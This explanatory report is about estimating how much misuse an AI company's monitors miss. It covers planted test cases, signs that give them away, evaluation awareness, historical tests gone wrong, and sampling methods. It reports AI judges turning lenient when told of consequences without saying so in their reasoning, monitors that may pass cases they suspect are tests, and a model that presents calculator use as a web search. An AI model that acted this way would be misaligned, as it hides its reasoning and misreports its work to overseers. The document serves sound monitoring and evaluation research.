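*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result in network security. A detector trained on synthetic traffic had an F1 score of 0.96 on real traffic, within 0.01 of a detector trained on real data. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But mixing synthetic traffic into the real training data without controlling the proportions lowered the score to 0.87. Leaked planted cases could therefore make a monitor worse while its measured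 detection rate improved. However, according to *An Adaptable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System to Zero-Day Attacks* (2021), the "real" traffic came from an emulated network, so these results may not carry over to a live one.

### Signatures that real misuse lacks

A monitor can also learn a feature that planted cases share and real misuse lacks. This signature then helps it catch planted cases it has never seen.

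Datasets for training intrusion detectors contain many such signatures. One of the best known, in the DARPA 1999 dataset, involves the time to live (TTL), a number in each packet that falls by one at every router. *An Adaptable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System* reports that most attack packets had a TTL of 126 or 253, values that no harmless packet had. A detector could do very well on this dataset by reading only the TTL, which depends on the sending machine and its distance, not on what the attack does.

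*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that in a newer dataset, 99.5% of the 680,865 attack records in six categories came from a single machine. The dataset's makers had also recorded each type of attack in its own period, so the time alone could identify the type. An AI company would create the same problem if it sent all its planted cases from one office network on Tuesday afternoons.

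Removing the most obvious signature may leave others that a monitor can use. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes a detector trained on one dataset and tested on another. With TTL removed, the detector missed 97% of attacks in the second dataset. It missed 99% when packet lengths were also removed, and the miss rate fell to 13% only after the researchers removed a third group of suspect features. A company that gives its test accounts a more realistic age should therefore check whether writing style or timing still gives them away.

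The signs of a planted conversation are less obvious. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied automated audits, in which one AI model poses as a user to test another. When an AI judge distinguished the audits from real coding sessions, its reasons included code and files that were "too clean", unrealistic user behaviour and artificial pressure on the model being tested.

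The AI model used to generate a case can also make it recognisable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had six models judge whether real coding sessions were tests. All six rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Differences between the models that produced the sessions explained about 11% of the variation in the judges' scores, and the effect persisted even when the researchers regenerated the last nine messages with another model. If one model writes all of a company's planted cases, its style could likewise help a monitor recognise them.

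A signature raises the detection rate only if the monitor associates it with misuse, usually because planted cases have leaked into training or because a rule treats, say, new accounts more strictly. Otherwise the signature may have no effect, or even lower the rate. For example, an invented fraudster's tidy, polite messages might look more like ordinary business than a real fraudster's messages do.

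### Training a classifier to find signatures

To look for signatures, a company can train a separate classifier to tell planted cases from confirmed real misuse by scoring how likely each case is to be planted. The company then tests the classifier on cases left out of its training. All variants of a script go in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier can't succeed by memorising the script.

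The usual measure of success is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted case scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. For example, three planted cases might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real ones 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The first planted case scores higher than all three real cases, the second higher than two, and the third higher than one. That is six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67.

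An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, and one near 1 means that the planted cases have features that identify them as planted. Six cases are far too few for this check. Even with 50 cases in each group, a classifier that guessed at random would score between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests. With 200 in each group, the range narrows to between 0.44 and 0.56.

Planted cases should be compared with real misuse of the same type. If most planted cases are fraud and most confirmed real cases are hacking, the classifier can separate them by subject. Comparing planted misuse with ordinary traffic would also be misleading. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, it tended to pick the harmful ones as tests.

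A language model can do a version of this check without training. Kissane and colleagues showed their judge model one audit and one real session at a time and asked which was more realistic. The judge chose the audit 4.6% of the time, roughly equivalent to an AUC of 0.95. When the auditing model could draw on real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool definitions and code, the judge chose the audit 32.8% of the time, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.67.

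In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI got closer to parity between simulated and real sessions. They replayed employees' coding sessions with another model simulating the software tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and other records, the judge took the simulated version for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6%. But the team had spent eight rounds tuning the simulator against this judge, while also strengthening the judge, so a different judge might still be able to tell the two apart.

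A classifier's low accuracy is weak evidence that synthetic cases pass as real. In *OSynth* (2026), a benchmark that uses synthetic meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4 sorted 50 real and 50 synthetic transcripts with 59% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It labelled 91 of the 100 as real, but all nine that it labelled as synthetic were synthetic. People who worked in meeting transcription also noticed cues in some of the synthetic excerpts, such as overly explicit agendas and people hardly ever talking over each other.

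A company can test its classifier by adding a known mark to some of the planted cases and checking whether the classifier finds it. If the classifier is a language model, the company should try several questions, since Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set lowered the AUC by up to 0.08 for some models. The company can also train simple classifiers on one feature at a time, such as account age, which *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) recommends for finding suspect features. If account age alone gives an AUC of 0.9, the company knows to repair that feature in the planted cases.

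Even a strong classifier can compare planted cases only with misuse already caught. Planted cases could match caught misuse perfectly and still be unlike the misuse that gets through. If a writer deliberately makes planted cases subtler than the caught ones, the AUC may be high because of that subtlety, which is no reason to discard them. A high AUC also doesn't show that the monitor uses the signature, just as some visible flaws in projected X-ray images didn't help airport screeners.

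### Language models that infer a test

A language model used as a monitor might recognise that a conversation is a test even if it has never trained on a planted case. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and have measured it mostly in models being tested.

Li and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark in which the best of nine models distinguished test transcripts from transcripts of real use with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts of agents. In their own benchmark of 746 transcripts, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models, so the problem of models recognising tests will probably grow.

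Conventional tests are especially easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A carefully planted misuse case wouldn't contain those cues, so GPT-5.2 should recognise a smaller share of planted cases.

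Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often stated that it was under evaluation. A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Li and colleagues report that *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) detected this distinction in a model's internal activity.

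None of these measurements concerns a model working as a misuse monitor. The judges in Li's and Williams's studies read finished conversations, as a monitor does, but the researchers asked them directly whether each one was a test. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. No published work appears to measure how often a monitor recognises planted cases while looking for misuse, or whether recognition changes its verdict.

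A monitor that suspects a case is a test might flag it because that is evidently the expected answer, or pass it because nobody is in danger. The second possibility is more worrying because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real harmful conversations for tests. A monitor that made the same mistake and passed suspected tests would miss real misuse.

The closest evidence comes from studies of AI models as judges. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to rate the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about the ratings' consequences. Most of the changes made the ratings more lenient. In the largest change, a version of DeepSeek-R1 rated 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe under neutral instructions, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the rated model's release to millions of users. A keyword search found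 no mention of these consequences in its written reasoning. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that labels such as "expert" or "new" swayed judges that rarely acknowledged them.

These experiments tested the effect of stated consequences and labels, not of recognising a test, but they suggest that a company can't rule out test awareness by reading its monitor's reasoning. It could instead adapt Gupta's design by giving the monitor the same conversations in two sessions, telling it in one that they come from live traffic and in the other that some are tests. If the verdicts differ, the monitor's beliefs about testing affect its work.

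### Keeping planted cases out of training

The most direct remedy for leakage is to use the register of planted cases to remove them from the training data. The search has to include summaries, reviewers' notes and any synthetic examples that an AI model has produced from a caught case. The company should match account and message identifiers rather than add the marker strings that protect public datasets, because a monitor could learn to recognise planted cases by a marker in the conversation.

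Engineers who tune the monitor should see overall results but not individual planted cases. This keeps them from studying missed cases, which would show them what to fix. One compromise is to give them a missed case and retire it from the test. Any new training examples of the same fraud should be written by people outside the testing team, or the monitor may learn to recognise the testers' style.

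Retiring cases after a fixed number of uses limits the damage from unnoticed leaks. If the replacements might share a signature, the company may also have to change the schedule and the AI model that writes the messages.

A reserved set can show whether leakage has happened. The company writes 200 cases together, assigns half at random to regular use and keeps the rest in reserve. A year later it plants the reserved cases once. If the monitor catches 90 of the 100 regular cases and 72 of the reserved ones, the gap is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 29. Because the cases were assigned at random, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The company can't use the reserved set this way again, because the live system has now processed those cases and the results may influence the next version of the monitor.

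Both halves of the planted cases share the same writers and style, so a monitor that recognises planted cases by a shared signature would do equally well on both. To detect this reliance, part of the reserved set should come from an outside team with its own accounts and methods.

### Realistic text and harmless controls

Reusing real text removes many of the signs that a case was planted. When Williams and colleagues kept real ChatGPT conversations and regenerated only the last response, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% of untouched conversations. Imitating real text works less well. Kissane and colleagues gave their auditing model real users' messages as examples, but the messages it wrote became only slightly more realistic.

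A company that rewrites real incidents should therefore change only what privacy and safety require, and choose incidents that the monitor hasn't trained on.

Some signatures will probably remain. Harmless planted cases can show whether these signatures affect the monitor, provided the cases share the planted misuse's writers, account histories and timing. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 planted frauds on fake companion apps, 25 of 100 harmless planted apps, and only 5% of comparable real apps. Something about the planted accounts is then raising suspicion, and the 80% is probably too high an estimate of how much real fraud the monitor catches. If it had flagged only 5% of the harmless planted apps too, the signature would not be enough to trigger a flag by itself.

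Controls also have to stay out of the training data. If they are included with the label "harmless" and the planted frauds are not, the monitor may learn to treat the marks the two share as a sign of innocence, which would lower the measured detection rate.

Harmless controls are less useful for detecting test awareness. A language model that suspected a test might read the conversation more carefully, flag the fraud and correctly leave the control unflagged. Its results would look like those of a monitor that was equally careful with all traffic.

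## Harm done by planted cases

Planted cases measure detection best when nobody recognises them as tests, but these cases can also do the most harm, because people respond as if they were real. In four incidents between 2010 and 2020, tests led to a police raid, a call to the FBI, a re-review of hundreds of software changes and two arrests.

### Explosives in a passenger's backpack

On 2 January 2010, Slovak police tested the sniffer dogs at Poprad airport by hiding plastic explosives in the luggage of a man flying to Dublin, without telling him. According to the Slovak interior ministry's account in the Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog found the explosives, but its handler removed one batch, got called to another job and forgot the second.

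The police soon realised their mistake and told the pilot before take-off, but he decided that the explosives were safe and left anyway. Poprad airport then sent a telex to Servisair, the airline's baggage handler in Dublin, rather than to the Dublin airport authority. The Irish Times' *Slovak telex said no threat from explosive* reproduces the message, which described the sample as "not dangerous" and "only used for dog training". Servisair received hundreds of such messages a day, and its staff thought the material only imitated explosives. The sample was 90 grams of RDX, a high explosive, according to Vilikovská's *Flight passenger in bungled explosives exercise to get compensation* (2010).

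The airport authority learned of the explosives three days after the flight, when Slovak police phoned. Irish police raided the man's flat and arrested him, although Slovak officials had told him the evening before that the Irish authorities knew about the situation. The police released him a few hours later.

Slovakia apologised and later agreed to compensate him. The interior minister also banned the use of real explosives in passengers' luggage, as Vilikovská (2010) reports in *Slovak Interior Minister says real explosives no longer used for trainings*. Before the accident, police had already been using dummies, a safer method, in some of these exercises.

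### A phishing test reported to the FBI

In August 2018 the Michigan Democratic Party asked DigiDems, a group that places technology workers with Democratic organisations, to test whether party members would fall for a phishing message. DigiDems copied the login page of VoteBuilder, a voter database that Democrats use nationwide. Collier and Cramer's *A Progressive Tech Fellowship Accidentally Made Everyone Think Democrats Were Getting Hacked* calls this an unusual choice for such a test because the page belonged to an outside supplier. Nobody had told the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the national party's governing body, about the test.

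The security firm Lookout found the copied page as soon as it went live, before DigiDems had tested anyone, according to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says 'Hacking Attempt' Was Just a Phishing Test*. The company hosting the page suspended the account. The DNC contacted the FBI and locked every voter-file account that had been dormant for more than 90 days. Vice's *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves* reports that some volunteers then couldn't log in to knock on doors or phone voters.

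The DNC said it would write rules for state parties' future tests. Its security chief, Bob Lord, still wanted to encourage phishing tests but said testers have to notify other relevant parties (Barrow, 2018, *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*). The exercise revealed nothing about Michigan's party members, but it accidentally became a blind test of the DNC, which reacted quickly once outsiders had noticed the page.

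### Flawed patches sent to Linux

Linux, the core of an operating system, depends on maintainers who review patches (proposed changes) from contributors around the world. In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would notice that patches fixing a small bug also created a security flaw.

Wu and Lu (2020) describe their procedure in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*. They sent Linux maintainers three flawed patches, each changing fewer than five lines, from an email account that didn't identify them. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct version. None of the flawed patches entered Linux. They had not asked for an ethics review beforehand, and their university's review board later decided that the study was not human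 research.

The maintainers had not agreed to any of this. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers apologized and explained that they didn't ask permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout".

Most of the extra work came eight months later, in April 2021, after a member of the same research group sent a faulty patch that he attributed to a new bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought it was another experiment. Edge (2021) reports in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that Kroah-Hartman prepared to undo 190 earlier patches from the university and told other maintainers to reject new ones by default.

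Developers then re-reviewed 435 contributions linked to the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that they found 349 correct and 39 still in need of fixing. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the final report thanked for this work. The researchers said they had planted only three flawed patches, but by then the maintainers had little reason to believe them. A register of the planted patches, held from the start by someone the maintainers trusted, might have made much of the re-review unnecessary.

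The researchers withdrew their paper, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2021), which had accepted it, announced an ethics review board. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to get the explicit agreement of individual developers for any experiment on their behaviour, and state that developers do not consent to receiving intentionally flawed patches. One maintainer told the researchers that he had become much less inclined to accept minor fixes from strangers. That may stop some malicious patches, but it also turns away honest newcomers.

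### Testers arrested in a courthouse

In September 2019 Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security firm Coalfire Labs, broke into the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. The state's judicial branch had hired them to test its security and authorised physical tests at five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). They set off the alarm on purpose to see how quickly police would respond, then waited for officers to arrive, as Kennedy, of another security firm, explains in *A Message of Support*.

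Six law enforcement officials told the security testers, DeMercurio and Wynn, that they were free to go, according to the testers' side's account in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Both testers still went to jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributes the arrests to a miscommunication between the judicial branch and local law enforcement.

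The testers had written authorisation from the state's courts, but county officials still treated them as burglars. The case against them ended after about four months. In January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging wrongful arrest and defamation.

### How the same failures could happen at an AI company

| Failure | Incident | Possible equivalent at an AI company |
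|---|---|---|
| Losing the case | Slovak explosives | A forgotten test account stays open, and banning it later also bans a real customer |
| Alarming outsiders | Slovak explosives, phishing page | The company reports an invented attacker to the police |
| Wasting reviewers' time | Linux patches | Investigators spend days on a fraud ring that doesn't exist |
| Deceiving people without consent | Slovak explosives, Linux patches | A reviewer worries about a suicidal user who turns out to be fictional |
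| Exceeding authority | Phishing page, and allegedly the courthouse | A tester copies another firm's website or makes illegal material |

An AI model may answer a planted request for weapons instructions, a danger that none of these incidents involved. The test would then have created dangerous text, which would be stored in the company's logs and shown to reviewers.

### Harmless stand-ins

Testers can keep dangerous text out of the logs by replacing the model's answer with a prepared, harmless one before the monitor reads it, or by asking about a safe process that resembles the dangerous one. But if the monitor doesn't flag the conversation, the company can't simply count a miss, because the monitor may have correctly classified the content as harmless. The substitute can also reveal the test. A reviewer who looks up an invented toxin and finds no trace of it will probably guess that the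 case was planted.

Some material is unlawful in any realistic form. Many countries prohibit making or possessing images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, and testing a detector is not generally a defence. A company should get legal advice before planting anything in this area, even text.

A company can test part of its detection system without using real abuse images. Services often look for known abuse images by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list. The company could add the fingerprint of an ordinary photograph, such as one of a teapot, to the list and upload the photograph from a test account. If an alert reaches the right team, the matching and routing work. This is only a liveness check, because it doesn't show whether the system would recognise a new abuse image. It also doesn't test the reviewers' judgment, because the photograph is obviously harmless.

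### Stopping reports and bans

The most important safeguard for people outside the company is a software check on every report before it leaves the company. The software compares the accounts named in the report with the register of planted cases and holds the report back if any match. This check should come after the reviewer's final decision, so that the test covers everything up to that point.

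At least two of the few named people who can read the register should always be on call, with the authority to stop a report or a ban. In Poprad, the police knew about the explosives before take-off, but the plane left anyway. Every planted case should also have an end date, when someone who holds the register checks that all its accounts are closed and all its messages are accounted for. These dates should vary, because reviewers could learn the pattern if every case closed at the same hour.

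Interception can itself cause harm if the software mistakes a real case for a planted one and holds back the warning. The software should therefore match exact account identifiers and alert someone whenever it holds a report. Interception can also reveal a test to the reviewer, for example if real reports get a receipt number and held ones don't. The software could give held reports a realistic number, as long as the company's records marked it as false.

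This arrangement leaves the last stage untested. The telex from Poprad shows why that matters. It went to the wrong recipient and described real explosives as harmless. An AI company could agree with the police or a regulator to occasionally send a clearly marked test report. That would show whether the report reaches the right office, but not how quickly the office would act on a real one. An unmarked report of an invented crime would be much more realistic, but it could divert officers from an emergency and might be illegal.

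Bans need a similar check because a ban on a planted account can spread through linked accounts to real customers. To test this safely, the company can plant a group of linked accounts and let the ban reach all of them. If the ban would also reach an account outside the register, a person should review that account before it is banned. With this review in place, the test shows whether the system finds the links, but not whether it would ban the right customers on its own.

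The company also has to keep planted cases from inflating its published misuse figures, but removing them can show reviewers which cases were planted. If reviewers handled one biological weapons case in March and the company reports none for that month, they'll know the case was planted. The company should retire such a case before publishing the figures.

### Limiting the load on reviewers

Suppose a team reviews 400 alerts a week and spends 15 minutes on each, or 100 hours. A cap of 5% would allow 20 planted alerts, which take five hours to review. But if one of them looks like part of a fraud ring and leads to a 20-hour investigation, that investigation takes four times as long as all 20 initial reviews. It makes more sense to cap the hours spent on planted cases than their number, and to have someone end a long investigation once it has served its purpose, although the company then won't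 learn how it would have finished.

A lower cap also delays the results. Collecting the 85 planted cases needed to notice a fall in detection from 90% to 80% takes just over four weeks at 20 cases a week, and 17 weeks at five a week.

Reviewers shouldn't be able to predict how many tests a shift will include. If they know that each shift has exactly one, they can relax after finding it. The company can vary the number at random below the cap and plant none in some shifts.

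Pausing the tests when the queue is long would spare busy reviewers extra work, but the company would then never measure their performance under the heaviest load, when they may miss the most misuse. A reasonable compromise is to plant fewer and simpler cases in busy periods, score them separately, and stop completely only in an emergency.

### Consent without a warning

People can agree to be tested without knowing when the tests will happen or which cases are planted, so asking permission need not spoil a test, although the Minnesota researchers thought it would spoil theirs. The radiologists described earlier had agreed to take part in a study, and none reported recognising a planted mammogram. Linux developers could similarly have volunteered to receive a few flawed patches at some point over the following year. Volunteers might be more careful than other maintainers, though, so their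 detection rate could overstate the whole community's.

An AI company should tell reviewers that it plants cases, what it records about them and whether the results can affect their jobs. Telling them may make them more watchful, so the results may not apply to a team that has never been told about planted cases. Notice to staff doesn't cover anyone outside the company, so testers need separate permission before they use a customer's account or copy a supplier's website.

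The greater danger is that reviewers will dismiss a real emergency as a test. Servisair's staff made a similar mistake when they read that the explosives were for dog training. Reviewers should therefore treat every case as real until someone with access to the register tells them otherwise. After a distressing planted case, such as a suicide threat, that person should promptly tell the reviewer that nobody was in danger, even though the company then can't reuse the case with that reviewer.

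## Other ways to estimate missed misuse

A company can avoid the risks of planting by looking for real misuse that its system missed. The most direct way is to read a random sample of the traffic that the monitor didn't flag. This can turn up kinds of misuse that nobody thought to plant, and nobody has to make the cases realistic. But when misuse is rare, almost everything in the sample is harmless.

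### Random review of unflagged traffic

The service in the first example handles a million conversations a day and confirms 50 cases of misuse. If 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged conversations is misuse, reviewers who read 30,000 of them will find about three cases. Scaled up to the whole day's traffic, that implies about 100 missed cases and a detection rate of 50 / (50 + 100), or 33%. But with so few finds, the 95% interval for the missed cases is about 21 to 292, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 71%.

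Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, work out how many items reviewers have to read. To estimate a rate p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, they need

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 96,000 items. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it is about 960,000 items, which would take 16,000 hours of work at one minute per item.

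Random review takes much less work when violations are common. Wei and colleagues labelled 400 comments from each of six Reddit forums to estimate what share of personal attacks the moderators removed. The estimated share was at most 10% in a politics forum and at most 84% in a legal advice forum. These are upper limits because the team had to assume that every removed comment was an attack.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when misuse is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If that share is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly condemns 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the apparent violations are false. At 1 in 10,000, there would be about ten false ones for every real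 one. A company that knows its reviewers' detection rate r and false alarm rate f can correct for both:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

For example, a measured rate of 0.19%, with r at 90% and f at 0.1%, gives a true rate of 0.1%.

A second reading of the apparent violations takes little work and removes most of the false ones. Missed cases are harder to deal with, because people are especially likely to overlook something that turns up once in 10,000 items. One solution is to plant known cases in the review sample. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted cases and find three real ones, the sample probably contains about five real ones.

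Pinterest cut the cost of labelling by more than a factor of ten by having an AI model do most of it and people check a subset. At an AI company, this approach would also reduce the number of private conversations that employees read. But a labeller built on the same model as the monitor may miss the same cases. The sample should also include some whole accounts or groups of linked accounts, because reading single conversations would not have exposed the dating-app fraud.

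Companies can sample dismissed flags in the same way to find misuse that the later stages wrongly dismissed. Misuse should be more common among flags than in ordinary traffic, so a smaller sample would be enough.

### Reading more where the score is high

Most monitors give each conversation a score, and missed misuse is probably more common just below the threshold than far below it. Reviewers can therefore read more of the high-scoring conversations, as long as the company corrects its estimate for the uneven sampling. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes YouTube's use of this approach to estimate how many of its videos break the rules.

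Suppose a million unflagged conversations contain 100 cases of misuse, 90 of them among the 10,000 conversations with the highest scores. Reviewers read 5,000 of those 10,000 and 25,000 of the other 990,000. Each case they find counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A case from the high-scoring group therefore counts as two, and reviewers find 45 cases there on average, which gives an estimate of 90. A case from the rest counts as about 40.

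This weighting makes the estimate right on average, even if the scores are poor. In the example, the standard error is about 22 missed cases, compared with 57 for a purely random sample of 30,000. A random sample would need about 174,000 conversations to be as precise.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. Reviewers will probably find no misuse there, but by the rule of 3, finding none in 25,000 conversations is compatible with nearly 120 missed cases among the group's 990,000. The company can't leave this group out, because any misuse in it is the kind the monitor is worst at detecting.

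At Pinterest, using risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. On Reddit, Wei and colleagues needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than with random sampling. The benefit was smaller there, perhaps because personal attacks were already fairly common and the team had trained its classifier on a different forum.

Sampling can favour high scores too heavily. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score gave an interval almost three times as wide as this narrowed one, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights.

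### Letting suspect cases through

When a payment company blocks a suspicious purchase, the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the company never learns whether the purchase was fraudulent. To find out, Stripe let through a few randomly chosen payments that it would otherwise have blocked, as Manapat explains in the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*.

In Manapat's invented example, a model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe lets through a random 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraud. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent and 20,000 were false alarms. Of the 900,000 payments below the threshold, 10,000 turn out to be fraud. The model therefore detects about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, a detection rate of 89%.

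The experiment shows the false alarms, but the count of 10,000 misses comes from cardholders' disputes, which Stripe would have received without the experiment. An AI company could estimate its false alarms the same way, but it usually has no equivalent of these disputes from which to count its misses. Someone defrauded with the help of an AI model may not know that a model was involved, let alone which company to tell.

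False alarms are worth measuring because they can make up a large share of all alarms when fraud is rare. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and its system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. At those rates, about half of the blocked payments would be legitimate even if the system caught every fraud.

Manapat recommends letting through more of the payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. The risk team can set a budget for the fraud it deliberately allows, such as $10,000 a month. But if Stripe lets through only 1 in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one counts as 10,000 in its estimates. Those estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period they covered. Repeated attempts with one card are also not independent, so Stripe has to allow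 or block the whole session.

This design is defensible when the likely harm is a refundable purchase. No company should answer 5% of the requests it believes seek help with a biological weapon just to check whether it was right. It rarely needs to, because reviewers can usually judge a blocked conversation by reading it. Meta estimates its false alarms by reviewing a sample of the content it has already acted on.

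### Capture-recapture

Two detectors that search the same traffic can be used to estimate how much both of them missed. Suppose one finds 60 cases of misuse, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second detector found 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests that it catches half of all cases. Since it found 50, the total should be about 100:

total = cases found by the first × cases found by the second / cases found by both

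Together they found 80 different cases, so both missed about 20. (Error seeding uses the same arithmetic, with the planted faults as one of the lists.)

Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*) tried the method on deaths at work in Norway. One official register listed 171 deaths and another 141, with 98 on both, which gives an estimated total of 246. The team then combined four registers and also counted 246. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, and some deaths may have been missing from all four.

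The formula assumes that the second detector is no more likely to catch cases the first one caught than cases it missed. Two misuse monitors will often violate this assumption, because crude cases are easy for both to catch and subtle ones are hard. Suppose there are 200 cases, 100 easy and 100 hard. The detectors catch 60% and 50% of the easy ones, as before, but each catches only 10% of the hard ones. The lists then contain 70 and 60 cases, with 31 on both, and the formula gives a total of 135. If neither detector could catch any hard cases, the formula would give 100. Both totals are too low, so the company would overestimate its detection rate.

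Passing cases from one detector to the other causes a similar error. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call this "precapture" in *Recapture or Precapture?*. In the first example, suppose the first detector's team sends 20 of its cases to the second team, which would otherwise have missed them. The second list grows to 70 and the overlap to 50, so the estimate drops from 100 to 84.

The estimate can also be too high if the detectors tend to catch different kinds of misuse. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, two sources of breast cancer cases overlapped unusually little and gave an estimate of 958 cases. Merging them and comparing the result with a third source gave 803. Unconfirmed false alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap.

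A third detector makes such problems easier to notice, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources. But a third detector can't reveal a blind spot that all three share. The best second detector is probably a random sample, because whether a case enters the sample doesn't depend on how easy it is for the monitor to catch.

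### Reports from outside

Victims, journalists, police and other companies sometimes discover misuse that a company's system missed. Their reports are strong evidence of a gap, since the misuse was real and got through every stage. The reports can also expose failures that sampling monitored traffic could not, such as an unmonitored route.

User reports can't show how many cases the system missed. Three reported frauds might be all that it missed or three out of 3,000. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, and they point out that some users don't report content they were looking for. This problem is worse for an AI company, because the person who sees the conversation is often the one misusing the model. Reports could also rise because misuse increased, detection got worse, or people learned from a newspaper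 article where to complain.

A company can calculate its detection rate for misuse that outsiders report. If they report 20 frauds and the company had already flagged 12, the rate is 60%. This rate may be a poor guide to frauds that nobody reports. The reports are probably more useful as models for new planted cases, since the company's own incident files contain mainly misuse that it caught.

### Replaying cases offline

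A company can also run stored or synthetic cases through a copy of its monitor. Developers produced most of their published detection rates this way. Nobody outside the test sees the cases, and engineers can repeat the test as often as they like, so it is the easiest way to compare two versions of a monitor before releasing one.

Offline replay, like the tests of sanctions screening, omits live routing and the reviewers. The copy may also lack information that the live monitor uses, such as account history.

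Some offline tests skip the detection step. Stripe gives its customers test card numbers that they can use in an isolated environment to produce a payment with a chosen risk level. A customer can check how its own software handles a high-risk payment, but not whether Stripe would recognise one.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has used replay to forecast how a new model will behave after release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. AI graders then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and lying about the use of tools. The forecast for each kind was the share of new replies that contained it. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

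OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate, and most of the rest were within a factor of five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and measured 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the live system. The team estimates that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

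Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It also can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it is of little use for the rarest and most serious misuse.

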